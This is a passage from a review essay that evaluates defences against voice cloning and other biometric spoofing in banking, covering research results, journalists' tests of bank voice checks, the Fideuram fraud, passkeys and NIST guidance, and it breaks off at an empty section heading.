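Lotto and colleagues call the attacker that uses neural networks adaptive because it learns from human typing. But it does not know the detector's settings, so the experiment tests only familiar and unfamiliar generators. They also worked with lists of keystroke times and did not plug in a device, whose hardware could add telltale irregularities or hide them.

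The detector also needs more typing than a login provides. Its accuracy rises quickly between 10 and 70 keystrokes, but an eight-character password may take only eight. It is therefore better suited to monitoring long sessions than to checking logins. Even in long sessions, an operator would need a verifier to check whose typing it is.

### Random prompts and challenges on calls

Cloning software can speak any sentence, so asking for random digits did little to protect the bank in Wang, Chen and colleagues' study. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) propose asking callers to do something that voice-changing software handles badly, such as whispering a sentence, saying it with a hand cupped over the mouth, or speaking while music plays.

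One study tested 20 challenges, which are tasks a speaker is asked to do so that fake voices are easier to detect. The 100 volunteers made 18,600 recordings, which the researchers turned into 1.6 million fakes, mainly with a voice converter that needs only one sample of the target's voice. Software then scored each recording on whether the speaker had done the task, whether the words were still intelligible and how natural the speech sounded. The AUC for telling real voices from fakes, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 with ordinary speech and 0.887 with the ten best challenges.

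The scoring software was not trained on the fakes, so it should depend less on the traces of one generator than Hong and colleagues' detector does. But the researchers picked the ten challenges because they worked against this converter, so the 0.887 probably overstates somewhat how well the defence works. Tests with two older converters gave 0.882 and 0.883.

Challenges can also stop working as converters improve. Six of the nine challenges that an earlier team had recommended were ineffective against the newer converter that Mittal and colleagues used. To counter attackers who prepare for the challenges, Mittal and colleagues suggest asking for several in a row and adding new ones over time. They expect there will always be some challenge that generators cannot handle, but they did not test an adaptive attacker. They also did not test commercial cloning services.

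The study also tested people on an even mix of genuine recordings and the most convincing fakes. Listeners alone were right 72.6% of the time and the software 87.7%. When listeners saw the software's verdict and could change their answers, they were right 79.4% of the time. When the software could also overrule less confident listeners, accuracy rose to 84.5%, still below the software alone. Mittal and colleagues prefer to keep people involved because a company cannot easily recover a genuine call that it has cut off.

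A challenge takes a caller about six seconds, and most volunteers were willing to do the ten selected. Some people would find them difficult, and Mittal and colleagues note that the software would need adjusting for callers with speech impediments. A call centre would probably reserve challenges for suspicious calls or large payments, so it would need another way to identify suspicious calls.

### Watermarks and protected recordings

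Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests of AudioSeal showed that a watermark identifies only the clones whose software added it. A mark is therefore strong evidence that speech is synthetic, but its absence shows very little. Watermarks could still catch careless criminals who use a commercial service that marks its output.

Another approach protects the recordings that an attacker would clone. Kim, Hong and colleagues make small changes to a person's speech before publication, mainly to spoil fake videos in which a face is lip-synced to the recording (*MUTE*, 2026). An optional component also changes the speaker identity that cloning software extracts. The researchers tested this component on three cloning systems and counted how often a verifier classified the clone as a different person from the speaker.

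| Cloning system | Original recordings | Protected recordings, weakest setting | Protected recordings, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2.5% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| Second system | 2.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Third system, which the researchers treated as unknown to the defender | 4.5% | 43.9% | 52.7% |

The third row is the most realistic, because someone who publishes a video can't know which software a criminal will use. Even at the strongest setting, the verifier still matched nearly half of those clones to the speaker. The verifier's similarity threshold was only 0.25, which seems to be much lower than Hong and colleagues' threshold, so a bank with a stricter threshold would probably reject more of the clones.

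Kim and colleagues, unusually, tested an attacker who knew about the protection, but only for the video component. On a standard measure of how well lips match speech, fake videos scored 5.66 with the original audio and 1.33 with protected audio. This attacker raised the score to 4.27, undoing about two-thirds of the effect. Six competing methods did worse. The voice component might lose a similar share of its effect, but nobody has measured this.

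Protection also slightly damages the recording. Speech recognition software got about one word in nine wrong in the protected clips. A person would have to protect every recording before it became public, and the method cannot protect videos that are already public or calls that somebody else records.

### Combining traits, and proposals for new ones

Checking several traits together can help if an attacker has to fake all of them, but it helps much less if a good fake of one can make up for a bad fake of another, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

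*BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals from a single touch on a phone. The touchscreen measures the shape of the contact, which depends partly on the finger's anatomy, and motion sensors record how the phone moves. In a test with 38 people, the EER was about 1% for each signal alone and 0.27% for both together. The system learns how the two signals fit together, so it can reject a touch even if each signal looks plausible on its own.

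The paper names three attacks and tests all three. In each test, eight people were the targets, with 100 attempts on each.

| Attack | Touches accepted |
|---|---|
| Another person watches the target and imitates the touch | 0.51% |
| An artificial finger with a copy of the target's fingerprint | 0.90% |
| An attacker presses the target's own finger on the screen | 0.51% |

A commercial fingerprint reader accepted 15.73% of the artificial fingers and every forced touch, so the study's results against physical attacks are good by comparison. But eight people are too few to show whether some users are especially easy to imitate. The imitators learned by watching, whereas Tey and colleagues' typists got detailed feedback on their timing and improved a lot. The study provides no evidence about synthetic touches, because no attack used a learned model to generate the two signals or injected data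 behind the sensors.

A proposal called LABBA has a much larger gap between the attacks it names and the attacks it tests. Halim, Chekole and Zhou (2026), in *LABBA*, identify people by how they blow on a phone's microphone, and a small language model decides whether to accept each attempt. The paper lists six threats:

- blowing patterns that score close to the acceptance threshold
- imitation by another person
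- theft of the template
- replayed recordings
- AI-generated sounds
- manipulation of the language model

The experiment included none of these. Its impostors were zero-effort, meaning that their samples were other participants' ordinary recordings. Halim and colleagues argue that blowing is hard to imitate or synthesise, but people made the same argument about typing rhythm before anyone tested it properly.

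LABBA's accuracy of 99.46% is also misleading, because a system that rejected everybody would be right about 98% of the time. With 50 people and ten recordings each, fewer than 2% of all possible pairs come from the same person. One of LABBA's best configurations accepted 0.21% of strangers' recordings and rejected 18.27% of genuine ones, while another accepted 0.38% and rejected 13.80%. Each decision took 8 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

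### Limits on attempts

A limit on failed attempts is easy to add and works well against attackers who learn from a system's answers. Hwang and colleagues' attack on voice verification reached its highest success rate after receiving 50 similarity scores, far more than a bank would allow.

Against an attacker who already has a good clone, the usefulness of a limit on attempts depends on the other defences. Suppose a bank used Hong and colleagues' verifier and detector, that the two made their mistakes independently, and that an attacker used the cloning system whose speech passed the verifier 82.7% of the time. If the detector missed 0.83% of the clones, about 0.7% of attempts would pass both checks, and a limit of three attempts would keep the victim compromise rate to about 2%. If it missed 24.84%, about 21% of attempts would pass, and three attempts would succeed against about half the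 customers. The estimate of half is probably too high, because a clone that fails once often fails again, as the results for WeChat and Azure suggest, but the first attempt alone would still succeed against about a fifth of the targeted customers.

### The hardest published test of each defence

Of these defences, only protected recordings have faced an attacker who knew the defence and responded to it.

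| Defence | Hardest published test | Result | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected recordings (Kim and colleagues) | Adaptive attacker for the video component; one cloning system treated as unknown for the voice component | Attacker undid about two-thirds of the effect on video; verifier still matched 47% to 56% of clones to the speaker | People protect every recording before it becomes public |
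| Voice detector trained on many sources (*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*) | 16 kinds of fake from ASVspoof 5, including fakes altered to mislead other detectors | EER of 0.14% | Newer generators leave similar traces, and attackers do not adapt to this detector |
| Voice detector trained on three generators (Hong and colleagues) | Eight unseen generators, 326 clips | EER of 24.84% | Criminals use generators like those in the training data |
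| Typing detector (Lotto and colleagues) | Unseen generators, tested on lists of times | AUC of 0.71 to above 0.9 across 12 familiar and unseen generators | The system sees about 70 keystrokes, and real devices behave like the simulation |
| Challenges on calls (Mittal and colleagues) | Three voice converters, no commercial services | AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 | Converters do not learn to handle the challenges |
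| Limits on detector errors (Kushnir and colleagues) | Samples from known generators | Error rate of at most 6% to 27% for six generators after further training | The operator has the attacker's generator |
| Random digits (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | Clones that spoke the requested digits to a bank's app | Up to 45.37% accepted | The attacker has only old recordings |
| Limit of three attempts (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | Clones played to the same app | Up to 69.45% of volunteers compromised | Another check stops most clones |
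| Watermarks (Wang, Chen and colleagues) | Clones with and without the mark | Almost no errors with the mark, no useful detection without it | Every generator adds a mark that the bank can read |
| Two touch signals (Ling and colleagues) | Human imitators, artificial fingers and forced touches, with no generated data | At most 0.90% accepted | Nobody can generate both signals and feed them in behind the sensors |
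| Blowing on a phone (Halim and colleagues) | Strangers' recordings only | 0.21% to 0.38% of strangers accepted, 13.80% to 18.27% of genuine attempts rejected | Blowing is hard to imitate, replay or generate |

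## What has happened to systems in use

Banks and government agencies identified callers by voice for years before Wang, Chen and colleagues withdrew cash with cloned voices. If cloning has made such attacks cheap, criminals have probably used it against some of these services. Public evidence of this is patchy because banks rarely describe successful attacks. Most of it comes from journalists' tests, institutions' own statements, news reports of a few large frauds and figures from companies that sell defences.

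### Reporters who called their own accounts

In the best-known test, Joseph Cox used an AI clone of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds, a British bank. He phoned the bank's automated service, gave his date of birth, and played the clone when the system asked for a spoken pass phrase (*How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, Vice, 2023).

A journalist in Australia cloned their own voice from four minutes of audio and used the clone to get into their account at Centrelink, the government's welfare payments service, according to Guardian Australia's *AI can fool voice recognition used to verify identity* (2023). About 3.8 million Centrelink clients had used the voice check. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Shari Vahl describes a similar test for the BBC on her accounts at two British banks, Santander and Halifax.

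| Service | What the reporter had besides the clone | What the clone opened |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyds Bank (Cox) | His date of birth | Automated telephone banking |
| Centrelink (Guardian Australia) | Their customer reference number | Self-service account |
| Santander and Halifax (Vahl) | Her registered phone number | Automated telephone banking |

All three journalists had an advantage over a thief because they could supply whatever else the service asked for. A date of birth is often easy to find, but a customer reference number is harder. Vahl points out that a criminal would have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. Callers can sometimes disguise their number, but she did not test whether that would have worked.

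Vahl's test was realistic in other ways. Her clone came from a radio interview, which anyone could have recorded, and it worked through studio speakers and through a basic iPad speaker in her kitchen. But an expert made the clone, so the test is weaker evidence of what criminals could do without such help.

None of the tests involved moving money out of an account, but seeing an account's details can be enough to start a fraud. Vahl's programme had recently heard from a woman who believed a criminal who said he was calling from her bank, because he knew about her transactions.

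A test in which a clone gets through shows that a check can fail, but not how often it does. If a check stopped 19 of every 20 clones and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would still get in at least once about 64% of the time. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that the Guardian did not say how many attempts its journalist made. Journalists also have less reason to publish when their clones fail.

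Cox and Vahl may have fooled versions of the same system. Lloyds Bank tells customers that both it and Bank of Scotland, which runs the Halifax brand, will use the voiceprint it records.

The journalists all called automated lines, where a few prepared clips are enough. Guardian Australia noted in 2023 that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) and one bank used voiceprints during conversations with staff. These checks are harder to attack because the cloned voice has to answer in real time. That has since become easier, as Clark and colleagues' cloning model runs in real time on a laptop.

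Vahl's banks, Santander and Halifax, both said that voice identification was more secure than traditional checks based on what a customer knows, and that they also used other safeguards. They may be right that it is more secure, since criminals can buy or guess personal details, but neither bank gave Vahl a figure for how often either kind of check fails.

### Who still identifies callers by voice

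At least three of the four services that the reporters got into still offered voice identification in 2026. Lloyds was offering it to eligible customers in February and Halifax in August. In March, Centrelink was enrolling callers by having them repeat a sentence three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. The Australian Taxation Office's *Privacy notice* (January 2026) explains how the office handles the data of callers who enrol or verify a voiceprint.

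NatWest has also kept its voice and face checks. Identity Week, a trade publication, reported that from 20 May 2026 the bank's legal basis for using this data would be its own "legitimate interests" rather than customers' consent. The technology would stay the same.

HSBC still offers its Voice ID service, according to its own web pages, despite a report that the bank has suspended it. On its *Telephone banking* page in May 2026, the bank was inviting British customers to enrol and telling them that fraudsters might steal a security number but "can't replicate your voice". In July, its *Voice ID* page for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man still listed UK customers as eligible to use the service. In August, the bank's United Arab Emirates branch was still answering customers' questions about the service in its *Voice ID FAQs*.

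The report of a general suspension of HSBC's Voice ID may come from a misreading. In its Hong Kong guidance, HSBC says it temporarily suspends Voice ID for an individual customer who fails the check several times in a row. Callers there get two attempts per call before they have to use a PIN. HSBC's published pages up to August show no sign of a general suspension, though it could have withdrawn the service since the summer.

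Some banks limit who can use voice identification. In November 2025, Halifax refused to register one customer and would not tell him why. He complained, and an ombudsman accepted in the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-6253088* that the bank could keep its criteria secret. The criteria may have nothing to do with cloning. Halifax warns only customers who use a speech synthesiser about synthetic speech, because some of these machines have the same voice.

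Another British ombudsman relied on the old assumption that voices are hard to copy. A customer of first direct, an HSBC brand, had complained that its Voice ID struggled with regional accents. In *DRN-5929733*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision from around the start of 2026, the ombudsman found the bank's use of the system fair partly because Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". Cox had passed a British bank's check with an imitation about three years earlier. The ombudsman was judging whether the bank had treated the customer fairly, not testing its technology, but the mistake made the check seem more reliable than it was.

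Voice checks can also inconvenience genuine customers. In the Financial Ombudsman Service case *DRN-5921701*, HSBC stopped a genuine payment as suspicious and could not verify the customer by his voice. He had to visit a branch to unblock his account.

Other organisations adopted voice identification after the journalists' tests. Biometric Update reported that Bank of Ireland was introducing it in 2024. In the United States, Piedmont Advantage Credit Union announced a launch for the beginning of 2026 in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*, and gave faster verification as one reason.

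In August 2026, Microsoft announced voice verification for its call-centre software, generally available from 15 September. According to Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), the feature can reduce fraud and staff costs, and it works with one-time passwords and security questions. The one-time passwords are optional, so each company that buys the software must decide how much a caller can do with a voice alone.

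### Altman's warning and the replies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned hundreds of regulators and bank executives at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint checks. He said some institutions still let customers move a lot of money based on a voiceprint, which he called "a crazy thing to still be doing", and he predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis" (Fortune, 2025).

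Altman was giving an opinion. Laboratory tests support it for checks that rely on voice alone, but many banks also ask for something else, including the bank that Wang, Chen and colleagues attacked. Altman also has a commercial interest in the subject. Biometric Update noted that he was warning about a future where nobody can tell who is human while promoting World, a system for proving that someone is a real person.

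Pindrop, which sells voice security to call centres, replied two days later. Shahbuddin (2025), in *AI Has Broken Trust. Here's How We're Rebuilding It*, agreed with Altman's conclusion but blamed reliance on a single factor, not voice biometrics. He argued that a system should check that it is hearing a real person before checking who that person is. That order is sensible, but the whole check then depends on a detector, and detectors often miss voice clones made with software they were not trained on.

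Banks mostly said they would add checks to biometrics instead of giving them up. According to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Stearns Bank combined biometrics at login with other factors and with warning signs such as a change of device. Bankwell was still considering whether to buy a biometric system. Jim Mortensen, a fraud specialist at the research firm Datos Insights, said the industry had long known that criminals could fool voice identification. He recommended combining voice with a PIN or security question and with software that detects synthetic speech.

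Mortensen and Tiffani Montez, an analyst at eMarketer, also recommended monitoring how customers type. The experiments with captured keystrokes suggest that this would help much less against an attacker who has recorded the customer's typing.

In October 2026, Liang (2026) reported in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* that some banks were testing detection in a supervised programme run by the city's monetary authority. Ping An reported accuracy above 96%, and HSBC was testing fraud defences. A single accuracy figure does not show how many fakes were missed and how many customers were wrongly flagged.

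### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters stole about €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the theft on 25 September. Trade coverage in October, such as *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026), combined the case with a detection company's warnings about cloned voices and video. But the fuller accounts describe fraudsters deceiving a person, and they don't mention a voice verification system.

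Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Someone who sounded like a senior partner at a large law firm then phoned to confirm the request. Molesini told his finance department to send the money to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026).

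Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), an Italian account that draws on Corriere's reporting, helps explain why Molesini believed the call. He knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. The fake Messina hinted that technical problems prevented Intesa from making the transfers itself, and the amount was normal for this kind of transaction. After the call, Molesini received emails that seemed to come from the law firm and gave the account details.

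The voice was therefore one part of a longer deception, and the public accounts do not show how much difference it made. The evidence that software produced it is second-hand. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, and neither account describes a technical analysis of the call. A human mimic could have imitated the lawyer's voice, although cloning is more likely if recordings of it were available. Il Post notes that such recordings of public figures can often be found in interviews, conferences and company videos.

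The fraud also differs from the cheap, repeated attacks that cloning might make possible, because a possible gain of €95 million would justify months of work on one victim, including paying a skilled mimic. The case shows that a cloned voice can help deceive a senior banker who knows the speaker, but it is weak evidence that ordinary bank customers have become worth attacking.

The thieves had more trouble keeping the money. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. According to Reuters, they recovered roughly €53 million, while about €36 million moved through a network of accounts into cryptocurrencies and remained missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained in these rounded figures. The recovery fits Herley's argument that cashing out is often the hardest part of a fraud, even when the imitation works.

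Other well-known cases also involved deceiving people. Reuters reports that in 2025 fraudsters mimicked an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which was later recovered. Il Post reports that in a 2024 case in Hong Kong, an employee was suspicious of a message but sent $25 million after joining a video conference with a generated image of the chief financial officer.

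Retellings can make such cases look more alike than they were. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes a phone call with an AI-generated voice in what appears to be the same Hong Kong case. A reader who sees both versions might count two incidents, or treat a fraud that relied on video as evidence about voices.

### What the fraud figures count

Goldstein and Sattar report that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, that voice fraud in banking rose by about 30% in 2025, and that about one banking call in 750 raised a suspicion of fraud. Goldstein founded and runs a company that sells fraud intelligence, and the article gives no method for any of these figures. The twentyfold rise could be from five attacks to 100 or from 5,000 to 100,000.

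Most of the calls counted in the figure of one in 750, or 0.13%, may be false alarms. The best published voice detector had an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. If a bank ran it at the threshold that gives this rate and nobody called with a cloned voice, it would still flag about one genuine call in 714. Banks also flag calls for other reasons, such as a suspicious phone number, so some of the flagged calls must be real frauds, but nobody can tell how many without checking each one.

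Counts from detection companies also depend on the detector and on who uses it. If criminals make 1,000 calls with cloned voices in each of two years, but newer cloning software cuts the number detected from 750 to 250, the company's count falls by two-thirds while the number of missed clones triples. If the company also tripled the number of banks it serves, its count could stay level and hide the change. These companies gain customers when the threat looks large, which is a reason to ask for their methods but not proof that their figures are wrong.

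Banks' figures for prevented fraud have a similar gap, because a system that accepts a cloned voice records a successful login by the customer. HSBC UK (2021) announced that Voice ID, then used by 2.8 million active customers, had saved customers from losing almost £249 million in a year and that telephone banking fraud had halved. This is reasonable evidence that a voice check stops criminals who have stolen a customer's details but speak in their own voice. It can't show how many clones got through, and it predates the cheap cloning services that the journalists used.

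In a Starling Bank survey reported by the financial news site Finextra, 28% of UK adults said that a voice cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. The figure shows only what people believe happened, and listeners in experiments often mistake real voices for clones and clones for real voices. Some of these people probably heard an ordinary scammer, and some people who heard a clone probably didn't notice. The question was also about scams on people, not attacks on a bank's voice check.

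In American Banker's 2025 survey of 125 executives in banking and payments, a third said their institutions had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result. These attacks may include failed attempts and fake faces in identity documents or video calls. The article on the survey also cites a Deloitte forecast that US losses from fraud using generative AI will grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast covers every kind of AI-assisted fraud.

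National Trading Standards, which coordinates consumer protection work in Britain, found that criminals had cloned ordinary people's voices to set up unauthorised direct debits by phone, according to Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*. They targeted older people, first calling them with a fake "lifestyle survey" to collect personal, health and financial information. The method is easier to repeat than the Fideuram fraud, because one call can provide both the details and a recording of the voice. But people usually set up a direct debit by agreeing to it with a company, so the criminals may never have had to pass a voiceprint check.

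None of these figures counts accounts that criminals took over by defeating a voice, typing or signature check. The closest is Santander's reply to Vahl, in which the bank said it had not seen any fraud as a result of voice identification. Customers complain when their money disappears, so many such thefts would have been hard for a bank to miss. A smaller number could easily go unnoticed, because the bank may blame stolen security details when its records show that the voice matched.

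Even less is publicly known about the other traits. The journalists' tests and the frauds described above all involved voices, messages or video, not typing, gait or handwriting. Reporters can test a voice check because it asks them to speak. Software that measures typing usually runs in the background, and customers may not know that their bank uses it or whether it influenced a decision.

Banks could produce better figures from records that many of them already keep. When a customer reports a theft, the bank could find every call that passed the voice check in the preceding weeks, compare the recordings with ones the customer confirms are genuine, and run newer detectors on them. It could then report how many thefts involved a voice login that the customer did not make. This count would miss some clones, but unlike a detector's running total, it would be based on reported thefts.

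## Authentication that does not depend on being hard to imitate

A cloned voice can unlock an account because the bank's check accepts anything that sounds enough like the customer. A bank can instead ask for a possession factor, which is proof that the person holds a particular device or cryptographic key. Recordings of the customer don't contain the key, so a model trained on them can't reproduce it. For most customers, the key is a passkey, which a phone, computer or small USB device creates for one website and uses in place of a password.

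### How a passkey login works

Passkeys follow a standard called WebAuthn, whose current version is the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication* (2026). When a customer registers with a site, her device creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. It keeps one, the private key, and sends the other, the public key, to the site's server, which stores it with her account. Each later login takes five steps.

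1. The server sends a challenge, a string of random bytes that it has not used before. The W3C's sample code uses 32 bytes and a time limit of five minutes.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device that holds the key, along with the site's address.
3. The device shows the customer which site is asking, and she approves with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. The device uses the private key to calculate a signature, a number that depends on both the key and the challenge.
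5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key and, if it fits, logs her in.

The method works because anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. RSA, one of three signature methods in the W3C's sample code, does this by raising numbers to a power and keeping the remainder after a division:

signature = remainder of (challenge to the power d) ÷ n

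challenge = remainder of (signature to the power e) ÷ n

In a toy version, the public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. If the challenge is 5, the device calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14, as its signature. The server calculates 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the challenge it sent. If the next challenge is 6, a thief who replays the old signature fails, because 14 still gives 5, not 6.

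Anyone can work out the private key here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split numbers of the recommended size. A real device signs a condensed version of the challenge, the site's address and some other data, rather than the challenge alone.

### What a perfect imitation would lack

In the game that Mor and colleagues analysed, an attacker's imitation improves with every sample of the target's trait. A private key is a random number unrelated to how its owner speaks or types, so recordings of the owner do not help an attacker find it. Temoshok and colleagues require keys that should take at least 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) operations to break.

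Like a passkey system, the bank app that Wang, Chen and colleagues attacked used a fresh challenge, but it consisted of random digits that a voice clone could read out. Answering a passkey challenge requires a secret that the customer never says, types or shows to anyone, including the bank.

Passkeys protect against phishing, in which a fake site tricks someone into logging in, because each key is tied to a site's address. Suppose a customer follows a link to a good copy of her bank's site. If the bank uses one-time codes, she types the code into the fake site, and the thief immediately enters it on the real one. With a passkey, the browser passes the fake site's address to the device, which has no key for it, so the login fails even if she doesn't notice that the address is wrong.

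Passkeys also make a stolen database less useful, because someone who breaks into the site does not get the private key (Muncaster, 2026, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*). The W3C's standard prevents one site from finding out whether a customer has keys at another, whereas typing patterns can link a person's accounts.

Requiring a physical device, such as a phone, brings back the cost of attacking each extra target. In the earlier example, a cloning service made it profitable to attack any account worth more than $1.46. If stealing one particular phone costs $300 in time and risk, and the thief can unlock half of the stolen phones, an account has to be worth more than $600 for the attack to be profitable.

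The protection now requires that the thief lacks the device or cannot unlock it, that the device is free of malicious software, and that nobody can get the site to accept a different key.

### What the American guidelines allow

NIST SP 800-63B-4, by Temoshok and colleagues, is one of four volumes that NIST revised in July 2025. According to NIST (2025), the revision took almost four years and drew on nearly 6,000 public comments. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, had argued in its comments on the draft that generative AI would steadily weaken face and voice checks. It asked for matching on the user's own device and for in-person or live help from staff.

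The final manual lets agencies use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a cryptographic key. It forbids voice comparison. For other traits, the system must have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, and should reject fewer than 5% of genuine samples. Biometric Update reports that the limit on false matches used to be one in 1,000 and attributes the change to better technology.

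The rules do not explicitly exclude typing rhythm, but current systems fall far short of the required accuracy. At a false match rate of 1%, which is 100 times the allowed rate, the best system in Stragapede and colleagues' competition rejected about 12% of genuine desktop samples. Voice systems are much better at telling strangers apart, so NIST probably did not single out voice for poor accuracy against strangers.

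The section on biometrics gives no separate reason for excluding voice, but its general reasons apply especially to voice. It points out that biometric traits are not secrets, that the false match rate (FMR) does not account for active impersonation, and that a biometric comparison gives a probability while the other factors give a definite answer. A digital signature either fits the public key or does not, so an operator can use a stronger key without locking out more customers, whereas a stricter threshold on a similarity score locks out more of them. The manual also warns that software for detecting fakes works only if the operator can trust the sensor, and that storing biometric data centrally creates privacy risks.

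The limits on failed attempts depend on whether the system has software that detects fakes. The last column of this table assumes a false match rate of exactly one in 10,000 and independent attempts.

| Stage | Failed attempts allowed | Chance that a stranger gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Before delays start, no detection of fakes | 5 | 0.05% |
| Before delays start, with detection | 10 | 0.1% |
| Before the biometric check shuts off, no detection | 50 | 0.5% |
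| Before the biometric check shuts off, with detection | 100 | 1% |

Once delays start, the person must wait at least 30 seconds between attempts. These limits would not stop someone with a good fake. The manual recommends that a system accept fewer than 7% of attempts with a fake trait. If a fake passed 7% of the time and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 52%. The real chance is probably lower, but the main protection is that the thief must already have the device.

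The manual also favors comparing biometrics on the user's device, because a central system can be attacked on a larger scale. An attacker who learns to fool a bank's central voice check can call the bank and try to pass as any customer, whereas one who learns to fool a particular model of phone needs physical access to each phone.

Following the manual is voluntary for private companies, so a bank that identifies callers by voice is not violating it. The manual also covers only logins over a network, not entry to buildings, where gait recognition might be used.

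### The work left for personal traits

Under these rules, a fingerprint or face can unlock a key that the attacker does not have. The trait only has to stop the few people who might pick up the phone, such as a thief or a family member, rather than everyone in the world who might copy it. A relative with access to both the phone and its sleeping owner is still a problem, as is anyone who has watched the owner enter the PIN.

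Temoshok and colleagues also allow a site to monitor a session after login for signs of fraud. The signals they list include typing rhythm, location, browser type and the speed of activity. If something looks wrong, the site should ask the person to log in again, end the session or alert staff.

A weak signal can be useful here because the next check is strong. If a thief has taken over one of 10,000 sessions, the typing system that catches 99% of strangers and wrongly flags about 12% of genuine samples will almost certainly flag the thief, along with about 1,200 genuine customers. Locking all those accounts would be unreasonable, but the site can ask for a new passkey signature in each flagged session. The customers touch a sensor and carry on, while the thief cannot continue without the device.

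An unfamiliar typing rhythm is a reason to ask for another signature, but a familiar one does not justify skipping a check that the site would otherwise make, because a thief who has a model of the owner's typing, or who pastes in text, may not look unusual.

### Getting a key onto an account

An attacker who can't copy a customer's key may be able to register their own key on the customer's account. In the W3C's example of registration, the customer may have logged in with an old username and password just before her device creates the key. If a thief has that password and logs in before she does, the site will register the thief's device.

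Temoshok and colleagues try to limit the risk of a thief adding a key to a customer's account. If the account already has two-factor protection, a person must log in with two factors to add a key. If it has only a password, the password is enough. They also require the site to notify the customer through a separate channel, which helps her discover the fraud but may not stop a thief who moves money within minutes. A bank could reduce the risk by limiting payments from a newly registered device for a few days.

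People also lose their devices, so every site needs a way to restore access. The manual describes four:

- codes that the customer saved earlier, for example on paper
- codes that the site sends to an address or phone number on file
- codes that the site sends to someone the customer trusts
- a repeat of the original identity check

To recover an account with two-factor protection, the customer needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus another registered authenticator, or a new identity check. A thief who controls only the customer's email should therefore not be able to recover the account. Sites may also add their own method, such as a conversation with staff, after assessing the risk.

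FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,400 organisations, 89% of which were confident that they could restore an employee's access after a lost passkey. That question did not measure how often an impostor could gain access through the same process. Of the confident organisations, 40% relied on a manager or colleague to vouch for the person, which is only as reliable as that colleague's ability to recognise a voice or face on a call. Another 41% had employees register more than one device or credential, which avoids the problem because an employee who loses one can log in with another.

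### Impostors who call the help desk

Criminals have exploited account recovery on a large scale. The FBI (2025), with agencies in Canada, Australia and Britain, warned that members of Scattered Spider, a loosely organised criminal group, had posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move the second login factor to a device they controlled. A strong key does not protect an employee's account if a caller can persuade the help desk to replace it with their own.

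Persuading a help desk to reset a password can take little work. Wells Fargo describes an attack on a casino in which callers talked a technician into a reset in ten minutes. According to Fortune (2025), a US criminal complaint alleges that a caller persuaded the federal courts' help desk to reset a password in January 2025, then took over two other accounts, including a magistrate judge's, and searched the judge's email for "subpoena" and "scattered spider". Vectra AI's *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook* summarises an FBI affidavit alleging that, in May 2025, callers using two internet phone numbers asked a luxury retailer's help desk to reset employees' passwords and the phones they used as a second factor. Prosecutors had not proved the allegations in the complaint or the affidavit in court.

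A technician at a large company has usually never spoken to the employee a caller claims to be, so can't tell whether the voice is right. The caller needs a plausible story more than a good imitation. Voice cloning would matter more at a small firm, or where a manager who knows the employee has to approve the reset.

The labour of each call still gives some protection. Suppose a call costs the criminal $10 in time and one in 50 succeeds. Each account then costs $500, far more than attacking a voice check with the cheap cloning service. But if software could hold the conversation for $0.50, the cost per account would fall to $25. Automation could therefore remove much of the cost of attacking each additional target through a help desk, even without copying anyone's voice.

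ValidSoft, which sells voice biometrics, argues that companies should compare help-desk callers with a stored voiceprint and check that the caller is a live person. This would stop today's impostors if they speak in their own voices. It would also give them a reason to clone employees' voices, and many employees have recordings online. The proposal is sounder if a failed match blocks a reset but a successful match is not enough to authorise one.

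A company can avoid most such decisions by requiring a second registered key, a visit in person or a replacement key by post. In one of the W3C's examples, an employer mails a new employee a security key that already holds a passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately, so a thief would have to intercept both. These procedures are slow, and an employee who can't work in the meantime will press the help desk for the same exception an impostor would request.

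### Fake help desks, phone codes and stolen sessions

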